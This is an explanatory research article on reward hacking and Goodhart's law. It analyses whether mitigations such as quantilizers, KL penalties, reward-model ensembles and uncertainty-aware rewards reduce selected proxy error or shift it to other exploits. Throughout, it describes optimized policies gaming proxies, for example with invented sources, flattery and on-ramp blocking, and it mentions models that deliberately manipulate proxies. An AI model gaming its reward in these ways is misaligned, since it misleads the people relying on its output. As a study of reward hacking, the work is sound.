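# Do mitigations for proxy gaming reduce optimization pressure or relocate it?

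## What is optimization pressure on a proxy, and what would it mean to reduce or relocate it?

Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, happens when an optimized system raises a measured score by exploiting the score's errors instead of doing what its designers wanted. It is the machine-learning form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so they reward high average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. Cars trained on that reward block the highway on-ramps. This raises the average speed because traffic already on the highway moves faster, but the drivers behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

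Here, average speed is the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes, and short commutes are the *true reward*, which designers can seldom measure directly. A perfect proxy would remove the problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that when a system may adopt any randomized behavior, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Researchers have therefore proposed many ways of optimizing an imperfect proxy with less damage. Whether these reduce the pressure on the proxy's errors or move it elsewhere depends on what "pressure" means.

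### Policies, reward models and best-of-n

A *policy* is the probability distribution a system uses to choose its actions or, for a language model, its answers to a prompt. Most mitigations compare the optimized policy with a *reference policy*, a trusted starting distribution. For language models, this is usually the version already trained to follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

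The proxy is often itself a neural network. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a network to the choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

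A network fitted this way is a *reward model*. Reinforcement learning then samples behavior from the policy, scores it with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models use the same method with whole answers instead of clips. For mathematics and programming, they also use automatic checkers such as unit tests. These checkers are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker which grades only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

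A policy can be optimized against a proxy without further training. *Best-of-n* draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied both this method and training. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large *gold reward model* in place of the true reward, an approach Laidlaw and colleagues later adopted. The gold model labeled the training data for smaller proxy models and then scored the policies optimized against those proxies.

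### Five mitigations

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted base distribution instead of taking the highest scorer. A *KL penalty* lowers the reward by an amount that grows as the policy departs from the reference policy. A *reward-model ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. An *uncertainty-aware reward* lowers the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. A *learned world model* predicts the consequences of an action, so that a system can plan or train on those predictions without acting in the real environment.

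Quantilizers and KL penalties constrain the policy without changing the proxy. Ensembles and uncertainty-aware rewards change the score. With a world model, the proxy scores predicted outcomes instead of real ones.

### A small example

Suppose a reference policy answers a question in one of three ways. One of these, the exploit, might be a polished answer based on invented sources.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
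|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 5 | −10 |

The reference policy's mean proxy reward is 0.104 and its mean true reward is 0.089. The proxy exactly matches the true reward on 999 answers in 1,000. Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of examples, called its *audit distribution*. An exploit this rare can easily be missing from that set, because a random sample of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no exploit.

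Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behavior of the reference policy. This one does, with a correlation of 0.27. It also scores a bad output higher than the best output, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists as the best-known harmful kind of flaw. A policy that purely maximizes the proxy gives the exploit every time and earns a true reward of −10. This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, which is that the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

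The choice of baseline in that definition matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a case in which two goods, happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources, and a proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to a total value of about 4.25 regardless of the starting point, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each good but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

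### Pressure as distance and pressure as selected error

One meaning of optimization pressure is the distance that optimization has moved the policy from its reference. Measures of this distance use the *density ratio*, which is how many times as likely an answer is under the optimized policy as under the reference policy. For the pure maximizer, the exploit's density ratio is 1,000. *KL divergence* is the natural logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the optimized policy's answers. For the pure maximizer, it is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. *Chi-squared divergence* is the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, averaged over the reference policy's answers. It gives large ratios far more weight, and for the pure maximizer it is 999.

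Optimization pressure is usually measured by KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures optimization effort by a KL budget, and Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. (With tied scores, as in the three-answer example, the formula gives only an upper limit.) But Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to worsen it. A policy can also change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

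The other meaning concerns the proxy's mistakes directly. Let the *proxy error* of an answer be its proxy reward minus its true reward. In the example the error is 15 for the exploit and zero for everything else. *Selected error* is the rise in average proxy error from the reference policy to the optimized one. For any policy, average proxy reward equals average true reward plus average error, simply by the definition of error. Subtracting the reference policy's averages from the optimized policy's gives

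**proxy gain = true gain + selected error.**

The equation holds for every policy and every method of optimization, as long as both rewards are on a common scale. Human comparisons fix a reward model's scores only up to an added constant, which cancels in the subtraction. For a related reason, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests reporting how much the gap rises over the base policy, to separate what optimization amplified from what was miscalibrated at the start. A difference in units does not cancel, and Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy models before they used the gap between proxy and gold scores to gauge how far a policy had exploited the proxy.

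Selection produces this error even when nobody has designed a bad measure. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent, unbiased estimates whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and all of that is error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make the general point that selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

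Optimization can select for error in the proxy without lowering the true reward. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimization then splits the proxy gain between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is true reward, which keeps rising. The true reward falls below its starting level only when the selected error exceeds the proxy gain. *Overoptimization* is the stage where the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls, because each further step adds more error than proxy reward.

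Distance and selected error can rank the same policies in opposite orders, as four policies from the example show.

| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Selected error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always good | 1 | 1 | −0.015 | 2.31 | 9.1 |
| 80% ordinary, 20% exploit | 1 | −2 | 2.985 | 0.97 | 39.7 |
| Always exploit | 5 | −10 | 14.985 | 6.91 | 999 |

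The policy that always gives good answers is more than twice as far from the reference in KL as the policy that gives the exploit one time in five, yet it selects no error (its figure is slightly negative because it drops the reference policy's rare exploits). Under chi-squared, the exploiting policy is farther from the reference, because the exploit's density ratio of 200 dominates the average. Wahi builds a similar counterexample for KL, in which a policy 0.013 nats from its base exploits the proxy more than one 0.280 nats away, because the nearer policy moves toward the overrated output and the farther one moves away from it.

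An exact relation connects the two meanings. Selected error equals the covariance, taken over the reference policy's answers, between an answer's density ratio and its proxy error. Moving away from the reference policy therefore adds no selected error where the proxy is accurate, but adds a lot where large ratios coincide with large errors. Distance still limits the total. Wahi shows that if proxy error never varies by more than M, selected error cannot exceed M times the square root of half the KL. For the policy that gives the exploit one time in five, that limit is 10.4 and the actual selected error is 2.985.

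### Reduction and relocation

A mitigation achieves *reduction* if total selected error is lower with it than under the same optimization without it. The covariance has two ingredients, so there are two ways to do this. Restraint limits the density ratios, and the policy cannot pile probability onto a few overrated answers. Repair corrects the proxy in the region where the optimized policy goes. If the designers discovered the exploit and changed its proxy reward from 5 to −10, a pure maximizer would always give the good answer, with a true reward of 1 and no selected error, however hard it optimized. (A charge for leaving the reference policy counts as restraint and is no part of the proxy.)

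A policy that never changes from its reference selects no proxy error, but it also makes no gain on the true objective. Low selected error therefore means little unless the true gain is also reported.

*Relocation* occurs when a mitigation lowers selected error on the route it targets while selected error rises on another route. A route is any separate source of proxy error, such as one type of answer or one feature that the proxy overvalues. Suppose the exploit comes in two forms, invented sources and flattery, each with a probability of 0.05% and the same rewards as before. A maximizer that is indifferent between them uses both equally, so each contributes about 7.49 to selected error. If the designers correct the score for invented sources only, the maximizer switches entirely to flattery. Selected error from invented sources drops to zero, so a check for those alone would show complete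 success, but selected error from flattery doubles to 14.99 and the true reward stays at −10.

A mitigation may both reduce and relocate pressure. If selected error falls by 10 units on the targeted route and rises by 2 on another, the mitigation has relocated some of the pressure and reduced the total.

A lower proxy score does not show which of these has happened. If a developer adds a mitigation to the pure maximizer and the mean proxy reward falls from 5 to 1, the new policy could be the one that always gives good answers or the one that gives the exploit one time in five, since both average 1. The true reward has risen to 1 in the first case but is −2 in the second. By the identity, a fall in proxy gain is the sum of the changes in true gain and selected error, and the proxy score gives only that sum. The comparison is even weaker when the mitigation has altered the proxy, because the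 scores before and after come from different measures. Separating the two terms requires an independent estimate of the true reward, such as fresh human judgments or, in an experiment, a gold reward model.

### Where the pressure can go

When a mitigation relocates optimization pressure, the best-documented destination is another feature of the answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which points to the penalty as the cause. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that correcting for length did not relieve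 overoptimization and might worsen it. That result fits relocation but does not establish it, because the study did not identify where the error went.

Methods that keep a policy near its reference can still let optimization favor the reference policy's own mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the argument for quantilizers that random choice from a trusted distribution seldom picks a large error, which assumes that large errors are rare in that distribution. Wahi calculates a case in which they are common. The base policy gives a worthless answer half the time, and the proxy scores that answer at 0.90 out of 1. Even tightly limited optimization then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

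Combining the scores of several reward models removes much of the influence of an error that only one of them makes, but doesn't reduce the influence of an error they all share. Christiano and colleagues averaged an ensemble of reward models in 2017, but they trained every model on samples from the same pool of human comparisons, so every model could learn a mistake that was common in the pool.

Uncertainty-aware rewards also miss confident errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken training updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward, which requires some way to identify those cases. If the reward model in the running example gave the exploit its score of 5 with no measured uncertainty, an uncertainty discount would leave that score unchanged and could lower the score of an unusual but good answer.

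A world model adds predictions that can also be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with learned models often restrains the policy in some way, because such models may fail outside the data they learned from. A planner that searches predicted outcomes for a high score will favor actions whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones. Even if the proxy scored every real outcome correctly, the planner would still choose an exploit if the world model wrongly predicted a sufficiently good outcome for it.

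## What happens to true quality when a proxy is optimized harder and nothing is done?

When a developer optimizes harder against an imperfect proxy, the true reward usually rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve extensively for language models. It is the baseline for judging every mitigation.

### Measuring the rise and fall

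Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following system, as their gold model. They made 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers to the same prompt, and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. After setting aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation, they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

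The gold scores followed two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let the reference policy's gold score be zero. Then:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score climbs early on, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Larger proxy models had smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the reference policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

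The constants differ from proxy to proxy. With the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score is 0.8d − 0.2d². It peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. (In general, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β.) At 60,000 draws the KL is 10 nats and the gold score has dropped to 0.53. It returns to zero at about 24 million draws. The decline takes this many draws because the KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

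For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. The decline is more drawn out than for best-of-n, where the score returns to zero at twice the peak's distance.

Selected error starts building up long before the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If it grows by 1 for each unit of d in the illustration, then at the peak the proxy has gained 2 and the gold score 0.8, so the other 1.2 is selected error. Gao and colleagues link the part of this error that grows in proportion to d to noise in the proxy, and they think the part that grows with d² comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

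Individual results vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 draws was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100 draws it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000 it was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model also makes errors, and this kind of experiment cannot detect the ones the proxy shares.

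### The same curve in the small example

The three-answer example shows how the turn comes about. (The good answer earns 1 on both rewards, and the exploit earns 5 on the proxy but −10 in truth.) Best-of-n gives these results:

| Draws | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Selected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
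| 22 | 9.8% | 88.0% | 2.2% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.38 | −0.05 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 3.53 | −5.96 | 9.47 |

At first, extra draws mostly replace ordinary answers with good ones. By 100 draws, almost no ordinary answers remain, and the proxy reward can rise only when an exploit replaces a good answer. Each replacement adds 4 to the proxy reward and subtracts 11 from the true reward. The true reward peaks at 22 draws, and from 87 draws onward it is lower than under the reference policy.

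A mitigation can therefore look good just because it is compared with 1,000 draws, where almost any restraint is an improvement. Drawing only 22 answers would raise the true reward from −5.96 to 0.66. A harder test is whether the mitigation beats the peak true reward. Stopping early can never do that, but correcting the exploit's score would allow a true reward of 1. Stopping at the peak also requires finding it, which means estimating the true reward at several levels of optimization.

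### Newer models and other methods

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter policy. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M. With noise-free labels, this fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation, although a fit to ln M did about as well for the smallest proxy.

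Their theory accounts for such slow growth. It treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of 2M normal values grows only with the square root of ln M. This value is a ceiling for any policy built from those comparisons, however the developer fits the proxy. Once M is large, squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. Within this model, raising the ceiling requires more information, though a penalty or an ensemble can help a policy reach it. Real rewards fit the model loosely, and the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined were somewhat skewed.

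True quality also falls when it is measured with an answer key instead of another model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used an open reward model to pick answers from Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when picking from 512 answers per problem. On harder mathematics it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on difficult reasoning tasks from 17.3% to 1.7%. The loss ranged from about a tenth of peak accuracy to nine tenths, even though the language model and reward model were the same in each case.

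For human judgments, the best recent evidence covers only light optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took texts that several people had rated, such as summaries and translations, and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. They prove that for small departures from the original weights, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A√KL + B·KL. This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. After estimating A and B from 30% of the texts, they predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than they could with A alone. But their tests stopped at a KL of 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two draws. They caution that a negative B shows the gain slowing but does not predict an eventual fall.

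Their formula does explain why the true reward rises at first. A is proportional to the covariance between the proxy and human-rated quality, so reweighting gently enough toward any proxy that correlates positively with quality will improve quality. Actual training may improve it less, since when Choi and colleagues trained a language model on preference data, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL.

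Direct preference methods, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on a summarization task with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat a human-written one. Under all three methods, performance rose and then fell as KL grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. With loose limits on KL, performance peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, but the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

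True quality doesn't have to fall. Wahi points out that a proxy with a constant error ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n cannot exploit it. Wahi also describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to mimic the expected vocabulary, while its precision at finding defects didn't improve. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the true reward can change as n grows in best-of-n: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem allows at most one turning point, but that requires a further condition on how the true reward varies with the proxy score. If the small example also contained an answer with a one-in-a-million chance, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 20, the true reward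 would rise, fall and then rise again.

The policies in all these experiments are small by 2026 standards. The main evidence on policy size comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Policies of both sizes peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

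### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues show that there is little room to avoid the problem altogether by designing a better proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the two rewards rank some pair of those policies in strictly opposite order. Their theorem covers the set of all randomized policies, and more generally any set with an open subset, meaning that the set contains some policy together with every policy sufficiently similar to it. On such a set, two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically.

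The proof uses the linearity of expected reward, which is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal reward therefore form flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel to each other, they cross, and at each crossing the policy can change in a way that raises one reward and lowers the other. This is true in any neighborhood of policies, however small. In the small example, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer to the exploit raises the mean proxy reward by 0.005 and lowers the mean true reward by 0.01.

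Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open subset. The same is true of the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every answer some probability. So although a KL limit can cap the harm from an imperfect proxy, it cannot guarantee that every increase in proxy reward is safe.

For any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, there is a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward but never strictly reverses its ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms, with a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms, no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the robot can randomize, the proxy can rank a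 worse policy higher. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with 60% probability, and nothing otherwise, scores an average of 1.2 on both rewards. Cleaning the attic and kitchen for certain scores 1 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward.

A particular proxy can still be hackable even on a finite set of policies. One such set contains two policies, one that always gives the good answer and one that always gives the exploit, and the proxy ranks the second above the first. But hackability doesn't mean that hacking will occur, because the definition counts every badly ranked pair of policies, including pairs that no optimizer would ever reach.

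### Why low average error is not enough

A perfect proxy is out of reach. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that even very low error on a proxy's training data does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the optimized policy earns.

The small example has this problem. The proxy is wrong by 15 on one answer in 1,000, so its average absolute error under the reference policy is 0.015. Yet the pure maximizer's regret is 11, because it chooses an answer with a true quality of −10 when it could have chosen one with a true quality of 1. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.000015, but the regret would still be 11.

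Low error does give a guarantee if the data cover every answer well enough. Suppose each answer has at least probability p in the data and the average absolute error is ε. Then the errors on any two answers add up to at most ε/p, so the regret of a pure maximizer is also at most ε/p. In the example, this limit is 0.015/0.001, or 15. For a language model, most possible answers have such tiny probabilities that the limit is useless. A mitigation can keep the policy where the data are dense or collect labels where the policy goes. Gao and colleagues estimate that the second approach raises the final gold score by βd ln k if developers retrain the reward model on fresh data k times during a run and α and β stay the same each time.

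Direct preference methods have a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a case with three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers has the lowest possible training loss, but so does one that always gives the third. In the paper's experiments, among models of the same size, how accurately a model ranked preference pairs had no discernible relationship to its win rate.

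Held-out error may still help in choosing between similar proxies, even though it sets no useful limit on the harm. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss.

### Why the true reward turns

Skalse and colleagues prove that harmful directions exist. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when optimization takes one. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space.

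An optimizer that starts inside the solid and follows the steepest path moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, where the frequency of some action has dropped to zero. The path then turns to follow the face, and its new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. After each turn, the proxy rises less steeply and the true reward is more likely to fall. Something similar happens in the small example when best-of-n runs out of ordinary answers to replace.

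Karwowski and colleagues tested what happens to the true reward when a proxy is optimized harder, using small artificial environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a learned reward model would produce a fall.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. Suppose the proxy's direction is at most θ degrees from the true reward's. A step φ degrees from the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ degrees from the true reward's, so the true reward cannot fall as long as φ + θ is below 90. This condition holds exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance is above sin θ times its maximum possible rate. With θ = 30 degrees, the optimizer should stop when the proxy's rate of gain drops to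 half that maximum.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it often stopped too soon. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule's guarantee no longer holds if the proxy is further from the true reward than the developer assumes. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but without this guarantee.

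A proxy can correlate positively with the true reward even when the angle between them is large. In the small example, the correlation is 0.27 over the reference policy's answers, but the angle is about 164 degrees because its calculation gives the rare exploit as much weight as the common answers. An optimizer that moved straight in the proxy's direction would lose true reward from its first step. Best-of-n still gains true reward up to 22 draws because the reference policy rarely produces the exploit.

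## Does a quantilizer lower the pressure?

A quantilizer limits how much optimization can increase the rate of any error, including errors nobody has noticed. The limit is a multiple of the reference policy's error rate, so the protection is weaker when that policy errs more often.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper. To build a *q-quantilizer*, the designer ranks actions by proxy reward and takes them from the top down until their combined probability under the reference policy reaches q. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of the reference policy's probability. With q = 1, it copies the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the reference policy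 might take. Researchers who study quantilizers usually call the reference policy the *base distribution*. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

### Why the limit is 1/q

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Q(a) is D(a)/q for every action above the cutoff and zero for every action below it. The action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q because this action and the ones above it have a combined reference probability of at least q. The density ratio Q(a)/D(a) is therefore at most 1/q.

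Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost C(a), a harm that the proxy misses, and that this cost is never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost satisfies

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a).

The sum on the right is the reference policy's expected cost. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the reference policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times, even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the 0.01-quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

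The limit also makes an audit of the reference policy more informative. If 3,000 randomly sampled reference answers contain no exploit, the exploit rate is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence, and a 0.1-quantilizer's rate is then below 1%. The same audit would put no limit on a pure maximizer's rate, since a maximizer could choose an exploit every time. Both bounds assume that the auditors would recognize any exploit in the sample.

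### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in the worst case. Suppose a strategy's largest density ratio is t, at action a*. An adversary can put all the hidden cost on a*. If the reference policy's expected cost is k, then a* has cost k/D(a*), and the strategy's expected cost is tk. For a given k, the strategy's worst-case cost therefore depends only on t.

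Suppose a strategy's density ratios can't exceed t. To maximize proxy reward, it gives the best-scoring action t times its reference probability, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This strategy is the quantilizer with q = 1/t, and no other strategy with the same worst-case harm earns more proxy reward.

A strategy that sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guaranteed limit on its expected harm, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the reference policy's expected harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, where a smooth reference distribution gives each exact angle zero probability. A method that picks a single best angle therefore has no guarantee, even if it chose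 that angle by maximizing a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behavior.

### The small example

In the three-answer example, good answers and exploits together make up exactly 10% of the reference policy, so a 0.1-quantilizer never gives an ordinary answer.

| q | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Selected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
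| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.40 | −0.10 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | −10.00 | 14.99 |

The true reward rises and then falls as q shrinks, much as it does when best-of-n uses more draws. The quantilizer's peak is higher here, at 0.89, than best-of-n's peak of 0.66 at 22 draws. But the designer still has to choose q well, because below about q = 0.012 the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy.

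If the hidden cost is the exploit's error of 15, the expected cost is 0.015 under the reference policy, 0.15 at q = 0.1 and 1.5 at q = 0.01. These tenfold and hundredfold increases equal the theorem's upper bounds.

A quantilizer uses the proxy only to rank actions. If the exploit's proxy reward were 5,000 instead of 5, the 0.1-quantilizer would still choose the exploit 1% of the time, and the true reward would still be 0.89. Selected error would rise to about 45 because it is measured on the proxy's scale, but that increase would not lower the true reward. Ranking offers less protection if errors determine which actions rank highest. This can happen at very high cutoffs when proxy error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

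### When the reference policy makes the mistake

Suppose instead that exploits and good answers each make up 5% of the reference policy. Its mean true reward is then −0.45. A 0.1-quantilizer picks each half the time, for a mean true reward of −4.5. The hidden cost has risen exactly tenfold, the most the guarantee allows, so the guarantee still holds. But no quantilizer with q below 1 does as well as the reference policy, because the pressure now falls on the reference policy's own mistakes. Selected error is still lower than under a pure maximizer, at 6.75 instead of 14.25.

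A quantilizer can also relocate pressure from a rare mistake to a common one. Suppose the reference policy gives these answers:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 4.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattery | 5% | 2 | −2 |
| Invented sources | 0.1% | 5 | −10 |

A 0.1-quantilizer removes most of the pressure and moves some of the rest to flattery. A maximizer always invents sources and never flatters, while the quantilizer invents sources 1% of the time and flatters 50% of the time. Selected error falls from 14.99 to 0.14 for invented sources but rises from −0.2 to 1.8 for flattery, so the total drops from about 14.8 to 1.9. The quantilizer's true reward is −0.61, below the reference policy's −0.061.

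MIRI gives an example in which the base distribution helps. An AI system could cut cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such plans are very rare in the base distribution, even if they score highly on the proxy.

### When the proxy can also underrate actions

Taylor's cost bound assumes that the proxy sometimes overrates actions but never underrates them. Carey dropped this assumption. In Carey's framework, the true reward is the proxy reward plus a *hidden reward*, which is the proxy error with its sign reversed. Human demonstrations serve as the reference policy, and their average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that people may forget to include something in the proxy but will usually still do it when they demonstrate the task. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how high and how low the hidden reward can go.

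**The hidden reward has a ceiling, c.** Quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The true reward of a q-quantilizer is at least

mean proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Taylor's original case is c = 0. A higher ceiling weakens the guarantee because hidden gains in ordinary behavior can offset hidden losses elsewhere. Suppose the hidden reward is +1 for the lowest-scoring 90% of demonstrated actions and −9 for the top 10%. The average over the demonstrations is zero, so k is 0, but a 0.1-quantilizer loses 9 every time it acts because it samples only from the top 10%.

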